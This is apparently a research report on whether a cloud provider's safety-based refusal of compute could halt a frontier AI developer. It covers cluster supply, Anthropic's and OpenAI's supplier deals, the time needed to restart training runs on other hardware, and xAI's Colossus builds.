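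The number of possible hosts is growing. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to reach eight gigawatts of installed capacity by the end of 2026, up from three a year earlier. The extra five gigawatts could power about 40 to 55 clusters of 100,000 H100e, depending on whether that includes cooling. In September 2024, Colossus 1 was the only site in Epoch AI's records with 100,000 H100e, and less than two years later there were 24 outside China. By late November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, Colossus 2, at 1,475,000 H100e, nearly 15 times what the run needs at the lower threshold.

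More computing capacity doesn't necessarily leave more room for a developer that has been refused, because the largest developers' compute is growing faster than the total supply. Epoch AI describes a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. Their share doubles to 40% in two and a half years, so smaller developers would be competing for a shrinking share of the total.

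A run of fixed size, such as 5 × 10^26 operations, becomes easier to place each year, because the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Frontier runs would outgrow even the largest sites if they resumed their fivefold annual growth. The earlier trend implied that a frontier run would need 500,000 H100e in mid-2026. In the late-November data, five owners have a site that large: SpaceX, Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Without Meta and the provider that refused, the developer might have only three firms to ask. A refusal by one provider is therefore most likely to stop, or at least seriously delay, a frontier run during a shortage. It would be less effective against a developer content to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 a year or two later.

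## How OpenAI and Anthropic added new compute suppliers

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest renters of AI compute, have signed contracts with new suppliers during the shortage. These contracts are the best public evidence of how quickly a rich developer can rent compute from a new supplier, although nobody had refused the two companies on safety grounds and their old suppliers kept serving them.

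### OpenAI after Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and at first OpenAI added other hosts only with Microsoft's agreement. In June 2024 Oracle agreed to supply extra capacity as an extension of Microsoft's cloud. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. CoreWeave followed in March 2025 with a five-year contract worth up to $11.9 billion, and Google joined later that year. OpenAI signed a first contract with Amazon in November 2025, and Epoch AI mentions another signing in February 2026. A refusal by Microsoft in 2023 would have taken away nearly all of OpenAI's compute, but by early 2026 OpenAI had four other hosts.

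OpenAI reported that the data centres it rents had a total power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100e. In 2025 OpenAI gained an average of about 108,000 H100e a month, which is more than enough to finish a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 145 days. However, these chips were spread over several sites, and OpenAI had probably ordered many of them long before.

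The deals OpenAI announced in 2025 are much larger than anything it had running. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* lists 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle, up to 6 with the chipmaker AMD, and at least 10 each with Nvidia and Broadcom. Oracle must find buildings to house this capacity, and in the third quarter of 2025 it leased more American data-centre capacity than any other cloud provider, much of it for OpenAI, according to a report by the investment bank TD Cowen cited in The Independent's *Anthropic announces $50B investment in new US data centers*.

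### How long Anthropic waited for capacity

Anthropic started with two hosts, Amazon and Google, which agreed in 2023 to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, according to New York Times reporting in The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion project with Fluidstack and, days later, a deal with Microsoft and Nvidia. In April 2026, it expanded its agreements with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, followed by SpaceX in May.

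The table compares the four agreements whose announcement and planned start of capacity are both public. The sizes and most of the start dates come from Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*.

| Supplier | Announced | Size | Planned start | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | November 2025 | $30 billion of Azure capacity | Minimum payments begin November 2026 | A year, unless some capacity came earlier |
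| Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 gigawatts | From 2027 | At least 9 months |
| Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 5 gigawatts | Nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026 | Up to 8 months for that gigawatt |
| SpaceX (Colossus 1) | May 2026 | Over 300 megawatts | Within the month | Under a month |

The Microsoft, Google and Amazon agreements depend largely on buildings and chips that were not ready when the companies signed. Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that by the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. If Anthropic lost a supplier now, most of these contracts would not provide replacement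 capacity for months.

Anthropic can, however, use almost any large cluster that becomes available, because it has built software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The software took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### The Colossus 1 lease

In early 2026 Anthropic planned for its business to grow tenfold in a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The company ran short of compute and limited how much customers could use Claude.

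On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre xAI had built for its own models. The site had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 300,000 H100e. That was roughly a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer site nearby. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year.

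Anthropic was probably using the machines within weeks. It raised its customers' usage limits on the day of the announcement, and its head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote that it would start running Claude on Colossus "in the next few days", according to Techopedia. SpaceX charged a reduced fee in May and June while it handed over the capacity. The companies were describing their plans, but their statements are consistent and suggest that the whole transfer took two months at most. Building a site this large can take two years.

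The transfer was quick because the chips were already running and SpaceX could spare them. Musk said the company had moved its own training to Colossus 2. According to Tom's Hardware, Colossus 1's mix of chip generations made it inefficient for training but mattered much less for inference, Anthropic's main use for the site. The lease therefore doesn't show that a developer can move a frontier-scale training run to a new host in a few weeks. Anthropic manages its compute as one pool, though, so using 300,000 H100e at Colossus 1 for inference may still free other chips better suited to training.

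Anthropic probably paid a high price for the speed. Renting 300,000 H100s would cost about $6.8 billion a year at $2.60 per chip-hour, which is the price Epoch used for 2025 plus the rise in early 2026. The $15 billion also pays for part of Colossus 2, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Epoch suspects that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Anthropic's entire bill for computing and infrastructure in 2025 was $7.3 billion.

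### A rival as landlord

Three months before the lease, Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" in a post quoted by IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He said he changed his mind after spending time with senior Anthropic staff and being impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public and needed revenue. One customer accounted for 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic.

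Musk also wrote that SpaceX reserved the right "to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This would be a private cloud cutoff on safety grounds, decided by the owner of a competing AI company. Willison called it a new supply risk for Anthropic. But Euronews (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release and that nobody had confirmed whether it was in the contract.

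The published terms give SpaceX a slower way to end the deal. According to Gizmodo, Musk described the original deal as a 180-day lease that either side could then end with 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $3.1 billion a month and extended the initial periods. Neither side can now give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits fall between April and June 2027. Unless another clause lets SpaceX suspend service sooner, it would have to give Anthropic three months' warning, which is longer than the seven weeks Unit 8200 had before Microsoft acted and much longer than it takes to copy a checkpoint.

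A month and a half after the Anthropic announcement, SpaceX also agreed to rent compute to Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, for $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). That would pay for about 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, but far fewer at the higher prices Anthropic may be paying. A developer without Anthropic's revenue can evidently still rent from SpaceX if its investors will fund a $6.3 billion commitment.

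### Why Anthropic still ran short

In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported on a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic told investors in the draft that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to provide all the capacity it needed.

The three cloud firms had limited what they sold to Anthropic but had not cut it off. The public prospectus, which followed on 26 October, lists minimum commitments of $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Still, these limits are the closest thing on record to several hyperscalers partially refusing a frontier developer at once, and Anthropic got around much of the restriction.

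By June, Anthropic had already signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease American data centres totalling over one gigawatt, according to The Information, cited in CNA's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*. Under this plan, called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the building and power and run the site, while Anthropic obtains the chips itself, mostly by leasing them. Anthropic also signed contracts with smaller compute providers, including Lambda and Nscale, and worked with former cryptocurrency miners, who already had land and grid connections. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic lowered its minimum site size to 200 megawatts and then to as little as 50. With Nvidia's latest chips, a 50-megawatt site would hold roughly 55,000 H100e, enough to serve many users but too few to train a frontier model quickly.

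Anthropic's search for more compute was at least partly successful. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and two people who knew Anthropic's plans expected it to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026.

But the extra capacity was expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half its total spending on computing and infrastructure. According to its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), this compute costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. Anthropic could pay because it earned about $17 billion in the same quarter. Customers still felt the shortage. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37%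 of those using ChatGPT.

Some of the promised capacity may never arrive. Anthropic had committed $895 billion by early November, but about $214 billion of that was in agreements that one side could end or that still depended on conditions such as a supplier's financing. Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a building, so Anthropic may cancel $34.9 billion of its contract, and Nscale had not found the money for a deal worth up to $44.6 billion, according to the analyst Patience.

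The smaller suppliers also depend on the hyperscalers more than they appear to. Anthropic lacked a strong credit rating, and Google guaranteed the payments for one of its data centres, in Louisiana. Google also designed many of the chips that Anthropic plans to lease from Broadcom. If Google refused to deal with Anthropic because it thought Claude was dangerous, Anthropic could lose Google's cloud and perhaps also some of the credit and chips it needs to rent computing power elsewhere.

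### What a refused developer could copy

Both companies were adding capacity, which is easier than replacing it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic used about 500,000 H100e at a single Amazon campus in Indiana. If Amazon had closed that campus to Anthropic in May 2026, Colossus 1 would have replaced about 60% of the lost capacity within weeks. Anthropic would probably have had to wait for new construction to replace the rest, while still trying to meet the demand that led it to use Colossus 1. A developer that rents from several hosts can keep operating after such a loss, but one that depends on a single host, as OpenAI did in 2023, would have to stop until it found another.

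A developer that was refused compute on safety grounds could match Anthropic's speed only if a suitable cluster were available and its owner were willing to rent it out. Few owners have 300,000 H100e that they no longer need for their own training. Reputation also seems to have mattered, at least for appearances. Musk promised compute to companies "taking the right steps" to make their AI good for humanity. A developer that had just lost its host over a dangerous model would struggle to meet that standard, though it's unclear how strictly Musk would apply it to a customer offering a billion dollars a month.

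A customer willing to pay enough could still find a seller. Paying three times the rate of $2 per chip-hour would add about $1.4 billion to the cost of a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, which a large AI company or a government could afford. The most likely seller is a neocloud in financial trouble. Patience notes that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%, a sign that lenders see a serious risk of default, and smaller firms are probably in a worse position. But such a neocloud would depend on its lenders and on Nvidia, its chip supplier, and either might object to the customer.

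## Restarting an interrupted training run on other hardware

A developer that loses its cluster halfway through a training run can resume from the latest checkpoint on another cluster. To do so, it has to recover the checkpoint, move the training data, obtain and test the new cluster, spread the checkpoint over the new chips, and check that the model is still learning as before. Copying a checkpoint takes minutes, as does spreading it over a different number of chips, while moving the data takes hours or days. Getting the cluster can take months, because another host must have free chips and accept the customer. If the new chips are of a different make, rewriting the software can take years.

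### The size of a checkpoint

A checkpoint, the saved state of a training run, holds several numbers for every parameter of the model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists what ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, saves: the parameter, a more precise copy of it, and two running averages that the optimiser uses to decide how far to adjust it. At 16-bit precision the parameter takes two bytes and the other three numbers take four bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters therefore has a checkpoint of about 14 terabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second, or a little over three hours at 10 gigabits a second.

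A developer could even restart from the 16-bit parameters alone, which take up two terabytes and would cross the fast link in under three minutes. The optimiser would then have to build new running averages. Even if the developer had saved the old ones, they would soon matter little. At a common setting, where each training step keeps 95% of the old average, the values from before the cutoff would count for less than 1% after a hundred steps. The developer would probably see a brief rise in errors and some wasted work, which is a small loss in a run of several months.

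The training data are larger. A text dataset of 35 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), stored at four bytes each, takes up 140 terabytes and would take about three hours to transfer on the fast link. Images, audio and video take up far more space, and ten petabytes of them would take about nine days.

The developer would not even have to wait those nine days to restart, because a training run reads its data gradually. A run that uses ten petabytes over 145 days reads an average of 6.4 gigabits a second. The developer would need to send only the data the run has not yet used, and could send it in the order the run will need it and start training once the first batches arrive.

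### Who holds the copies

Copying is therefore seldom the obstacle if the developer can still reach the files. A run normally saves its checkpoints to storage near the chips, and that storage usually belongs to the same provider. If the provider ends the contract with notice, the developer can download the latest checkpoint before the deadline, but if the provider freezes the account first, the developer has only the copies it already stored elsewhere.

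If a cutoff came on day 100 of a 145-day run on 100,000 H100s, a developer with no checkpoint saved outside its cloud provider would lose 240 million chip-hours of work, worth $480 million at $2 an hour, and would need another 100 days to repeat it. Sending a checkpoint to another company's storage every week would limit the loss to at most seven days of training. The weekly copies for the whole run would fill about 290 terabytes, or 15 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, so this precaution would cost almost nothing compared with the run.

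Any developer that expects trouble will presumably keep copies elsewhere. A sudden freeze would mainly hurt those that trusted their provider or didn't expect to be cut off. Some of them may still have usable copies by accident, because developers regularly send checkpoints to separate machines to test the model's progress. Wan and colleagues counted 19,844 occasions in six months when ByteDance rearranged a checkpoint for such tests. If any of those machines belong to another provider, the model's parameters may survive there even if the optimiser's state doesn't.

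A frozen account can also hold training code, records of earlier experiments and cleaned datasets. Code is small, and developers usually keep it in several places. Losing a cleaned dataset is a bigger problem, because producing it from raw material may have taken months of computing, and a developer that backs up its model every week might never back up ten petabytes of video.

### Interruptions on the same cluster

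Large training runs often stop and restart for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of that run, 47 planned and 419 unplanned. About 78% of the unplanned interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most often in the AI chips. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training. Even if the interruptions caused all the lost time, each lost Meta less than 17 minutes on average.

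Those restarts were much easier than a restart after a cutoff would be. Meta owned the machines, the checkpoints were nearby, and engineers only had to replace a faulty part and reload the model in the same arrangement. Still, the numbers show that every large developer already has the software to stop and resume a run, and uses it several times a day.

A new cluster also needs testing, because an unreliable one could stall a large run. Meta's run had an unplanned interruption about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Other clusters may be less reliable. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a Meta job on only 1,024 chips. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a job on 100,000 chips would fail about every five minutes and make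 hardly any progress. That proportion may not hold, since some failures come from software and don't depend on the number of chips, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much a run depends on the quality of its cluster.

Testing on a small part of the cluster isn't enough. When ByteDance scaled a run up to 8,960 chips, the Nvidia software that passes data between chips was slow to set up its connections, and sometimes it stopped responding or used up the chips' memory. Wan and colleagues write that these problems were not apparent in small trials. They rewrote that part of the system, then had to improve it again for tens of thousands of chips. A developer that arrives at a new host with software tuned for its old network should expect a few similar problems.

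Testing time is harder to estimate because companies publish little about it. A few days seems a reasonable minimum for a cluster that has just finished another large run. A newly built cluster probably needs several weeks, because engineers have to find and replace the weak parts before it is reliable enough for a long run.

### Spreading the model over a different number of chips

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers divide it. They may give different layers to different groups of chips, split the arithmetic within a layer among several chips, and run many copies of the divided model on different data. Each chip saves its own piece to the checkpoint. If the new cluster has a different number of chips, or the developer wants to divide the model differently, the saved pieces won't match the new layout.

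Restarting a training run on different hardware used to be a nuisance. ByteDance's engineers wrote a separate conversion script for each new situation, and running one to resume pre-training took 31 minutes on average. This came up about ten times a day across the company, mostly because chips had failed or become available.

Newer systems convert checkpoints automatically. Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Checkpointing*, describe one built into DeepSpeed, an open-source training library. It works in three steps:

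- it collects the pieces of each parameter from the files that the old chips saved;
- it joins them into one complete parameter, removes any padding, and stores this with the optimiser's two averages for that parameter;
- it works out which part of each parameter every new chip needs, and loads only that part.

The converted files don't depend on how many chips produced them, so the same format works for every arrangement of chips. The system converts a checkpoint only when the arrangement changes, so saving takes no longer than before. Converting and loading a checkpoint took 1.14 to 1.37 times as long as an ordinary load.

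To check for errors, Lian and colleagues trained a small language model of 350 million parameters for 200 steps. They then resumed training from the step-100 checkpoint in ten other arrangements, including one on a single chip, and compared the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data. The paper reports a difference from the original run of within 0.02, but its table shows gaps of up to 0.08 on a loss of about 7.4. The resumed runs were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the original, so the gaps look like random variation from adding numbers in a different order rather than damage to the model.

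A result from a small model at the very start of training is weak evidence about a frontier-scale run. The paper's strongest case is BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, whose training continued smoothly from step 94,767 in a new arrangement.

ByteDance's system, which has been used at a larger scale, reads the old pieces directly into their new places as the run starts, without a separate conversion job. Moving a 70-billion-parameter model from 2,400 chips to 4,800 took 401 seconds, and moving one from 4,800 to 2,400 took 116 seconds. Much of this time was spent restoring the record of which data the run had already read. In production, ByteDance loaded a 405-billion-parameter model onto 8,960 chips in 129 seconds, though without changing the arrangement. If loading time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would load in a little over five minutes.

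Both systems ran on Nvidia chips, and none of these tests moved a run to another company's data centre. The tests support only the narrower conclusion that changing the number of chips adds minutes to a restart.

### Checking that the model still learns

Before committing an expensive cluster for months, the developer needs to know that the restarted run behaves like the old one. The developer can check this by loading a slightly older checkpoint, repeating a few hundred steps that the old cluster had already completed, and comparing the losses step by step. This is essentially what Lian and colleagues did. The check requires the old logs and the same data in the same order, which is another reason to keep copies outside the provider's cloud.

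If the curves match, the check is over within hours or a day. If they don't, engineers have to find the cause, which might be a faulty chip, a wrong setting, or data that arrived in a different order. The developer may also have to change some settings. With half as many chips, for instance, it can have each chip process twice as much data before every update, which keeps the training mathematically the same.

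### Moving to another make of chip

The stored numbers in a checkpoint do not depend on the make of chip, but the program that trains the model does. Fast training relies on small routines, often called kernels or operators, for steps such as multiplying large tables of numbers. Engineers tune these routines for a particular chip. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, has a large collection of tested routines. Huawei's Ascend chips have their own routines, compiler and software for communication between chips.

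The equivalents are incomplete. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, describes their version of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. This version replaces substantial parts of the original and supports only some of its features, and the supported features change from release to release. The study covers inference, which is easier than training.

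A developer that trains on Nvidia chips can often keep using them after changing hosts, because most of the providers that could rent out a large cluster offer them. A developer has to switch to another kind of chip if its software runs only on Google's or Amazon's chips and it loses access to that company's cloud, or if it can no longer get Nvidia chips at all. Moving from Google's chips to Nvidia's is probably easier than the reverse, since Nvidia's software is older and more engineers know it. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is hard, and it is the best documented case.

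### DeepSeek's failed attempt on Ascend

After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Chinese officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

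The Register, in a story reposted in Slashdot's *Dodgy Huawei Chips Nearly Sunk DeepSeek's Next-Gen R2 Model*, reported that DeepSeek tried for months to train R2 on Huawei chips. It attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow connections between them and immature software. The account relies entirely on three unnamed sources. DeepSeek was starting a new model, not continuing a half-trained one, and it could return to Nvidia chips. A developer without that alternative might have kept trying and succeeded later.

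Huawei did succeed with Ascend in the same year. Its *Pangu Ultra MoE* (May 2025) described training a large language model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, with results that Huawei called comparable to R1. The run used 30% of the chips' peak speed. That is respectable, but if a developer had been getting 40% from its old chips, the same work would take a third longer on new chips of equal rated speed. Huawei's engineers also knew the hardware far better than DeepSeek's did, and they had used simulations to choose model dimensions that suited it. A developer in the middle of a run can't do that, because its model's dimensions are already fixed.

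### What Chinese developers have since trained

Huawei's chips have become more useful for training since then. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Post-training follows pre-training, takes less time, and teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The Shenzhen government, which announced the result, said the team had adjusted all of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters.

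This is the closest public parallel to a restart on another make of chip. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia hardware, so the team moved a model from one family of chips to another and continued training it. This was still easier than resuming an interrupted run, because post-training needs far fewer chips and normally begins with a fresh optimiser, so the team didn't have to match the old loss curve exactly.

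*Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that, as of 17 June 2026, none of China's top models was known to have gone through pre-training, the long first stage of training, on Chinese chips. Two weeks later, the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, and claimed to have trained it entirely on Chinese hardware. Meituan did not name the chipmaker, but *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) pointed out that the company used Huawei's communication software.

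*美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 数智前线, identifies the chips as Ascend. According to Meituan, pre-training took just over a month on more than 50,000 of them and covered more than 35 trillion tokens, and engineers never had to return to an earlier checkpoint. That would contrast sharply with DeepSeek's troubles a year earlier. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that Meituan's account was hard to verify because outsiders could not yet download the model at its release.

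The month of training followed about three years of preparation. 数智前线 reports that Meituan's team began working with Chinese chips in 2023 and had to solve problems with operators, communication and stability one after another. The team wrote some operators itself and rewrote basic ones to make the arithmetic more accurate, work that a developer on Nvidia hardware can mostly skip. According to NDTV Profit's *China's Meituan Trains 'Country's Largest' 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia Chips*, Meituan called memory the main bottleneck because each chip had much less of it than Nvidia's H800.

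Such a port also takes a lot of people. When the Chinese company iFlytek moved its models to Ascend in 2023, Huawei wanted the move to succeed and contributed a team of several hundred. At the peak, more than 1,000 engineers worked on the project at iFlytek's headquarters. A developer that a cloud provider has just refused on safety grounds could not count on this much help from a chipmaker unless a government backed it.

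DeepSeek plans to try again with its V5 model, which it intends to train on Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The training will reportedly use the Ascend 950 and take place in 2027 (Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). In September 2026 DeepSeek published programming tools for Ascend developed with Huawei's support, including libraries for computing and communication, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek said that TileLang, an open-source language it considers simpler than CUDA, had made the work more efficient. It has also published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei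 Ascend chips* (2026). Even if V5 goes to plan, about two years will have passed since the first attempt. The next developer to switch to Ascend should need less time, since much of this software is now public.

### One model on three kinds of chip

A company can avoid most of this delay by preparing its software for several kinds of chip in advance, as Anthropic did over several years. Even then, things can go wrong. Anthropic aims for the same quality from Claude on Amazon's, Nvidia's and Google's chips, but *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025.

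One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and had little to do with the make of chip. The other two appeared on Google's TPUs. On 25 August Anthropic introduced a wrong setting that sometimes made Claude insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and engineers reversed it on 2 September.

The remaining, more obscure bug affected how Claude picks its next word, a step in which the chips' results for the most probable words have to match. Some of the calculations used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the TPU, had converted others to 32 bits. The results sometimes differed, and the most probable word could drop off the list. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In August it fixed what it thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a fast approximate sorting routine. The fault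 came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic undid the August change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

These bugs affected finished models, and an experienced team still needed weeks to find them. Anthropic's regular tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A similar error in training could do more harm, because it would affect every update and each update builds on the last. But a training run produces a loss figure at every step, which a developer can compare with the old loss curve. This check would catch many errors sooner than user complaints do, though probably not one that makes the model only slightly worse.

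### Low, middle and high estimates

The table shows the total time needed to restart a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100s. In each case the developer copies its files while waiting for the cluster, so copying adds no time.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat training done since the last usable copy | Under 1 day | 7 days | 100 days |
| Obtain a cluster | None | 60 days | 365 days, during the port |
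| Rewrite software for other chips | None | None | 540 days |
| Test the cluster | 3 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| Convert the checkpoint and compare losses | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
| Total | About 5 days | About 3 months | About 2 years |

The low estimate applies to a large company that already rents suitable chips from a second provider and switches them from inference to training. The company already has its training data and a checkpoint less than a day old stored with that provider. Few developers could do this, and those that could would lose revenue for as long as the run lasted.

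In the middle case, the developer has weekly copies outside the old provider's cloud and finds a new host with the same family of chips. The sixty-day wait for chips is longer than Anthropic waited for Colossus 1 after announcing that lease, but it includes time to find a host and negotiate. A shortage could easily stretch the wait to six months or more, which would outweigh everything else in the table.

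In the high estimate, the provider freezes the only copy on day 100, and the developer can get only chips from another manufacturer. The estimate includes 540 days for new software, half the time Meituan took, on the assumption that later developers can reuse published tools. Testing and comparison also take longer, because an unexplained difference in the loss could come from the chips or from the new code. A developer facing this delay would probably drop the old run and train a newer model.

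All three totals leave out the speed of the new cluster. If the cutoff comes halfway through a 145-day run and the new host has only 50,000 chips, the second half takes 145 days instead of 72. The smaller cluster then adds a delay almost as long as the whole restart in the middle estimate.

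## xAI's Colossus and other clusters that developers own

A cloud provider can't cut off a developer that owns its cluster, but a frontier-scale cluster costs billions of dollars and normally takes more than a year to build. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, used Oracle's cloud until at least 2024, according to Epoch AI, and trained its Grok 2 model on only 8,000 chips. It then built its own data centre, Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee.

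### The 122-day build

On 2 September 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought 100,000 H100 chips online that weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds that others had told the company the build would take 24 months, and that xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days.

xAI saved time by moving into an abandoned Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building, and it used Tesla batteries to buffer the power supply, according to R&D World. It added gas turbines to the power it took from the grid. At one point it ran as many as 35 of them, which the civil rights organisation NAACP said had no permits. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* reports that xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15.

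The 122 days don't cover everything the project needed. According to Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, Nvidia said that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. The other hundred days or so must have gone largely on the building, power and cooling. Musk didn't say in his post when xAI ordered the chips, and Epoch AI points out that buying tens of thousands of them involves long negotiations and delivery times.

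Comparisons with ordinary projects can therefore mislead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the 19 days with the four years a normal build takes, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Colossus Supercomputer*, but the 19 days covered only the installation of computers in a prepared building, while the four years covered a whole construction project. Epoch AI offers a fairer comparison. It assumes that a typical large data centre needs 150 days from the completion of its roof to its first operation. xAI started with a building that already had a roof and took about a month less than that. Saving a month is still impressive for 100,000 chips at once, but much less so than taking four months instead of two years would be.

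The doubling may also have taken longer than the 92 days xAI claims. Epoch AI dates the first 100,000 H100e to 2 September 2024 and the second to 17 February 2025, 168 days later. Part of the difference could come from gaps in the public evidence, or xAI may have started counting after September.

### Colossus 2 and the turbines

xAI's second Memphis site is a better guide to how fast a developer can build on a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite and drone images and company filings to date each stage. Workers began clearing land next to an existing building at the end of February 2025. By 19 October, less than eight months later, the site had about 278,000 H100e. It had 1,112,000 by mid-June 2026, at an estimated cost of $35.8 billion.

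The large sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt (2026). Colossus 2 was near the fast end of that range, reaching almost a gigawatt of power for its computers in fifteen and a half months.

Musk announced capacity before it was built. In a January 2026 post reproduced by 3DTested, he called the site the world's first gigawatt training cluster and said it would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI estimated the site's computing power in January at 239 megawatts, and in August it expected the site to reach 1.5 gigawatts in February 2027.

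Much of the speed came from gas turbines that xAI installed just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval. In 2025 the state regulator told xAI that it needed no air permits because the turbines stood on trailers and counted as mobile and temporary, which allowed them to run for up to 12 months. The regulator has since given some of them five more months because the permanent turbines, which have permits, are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

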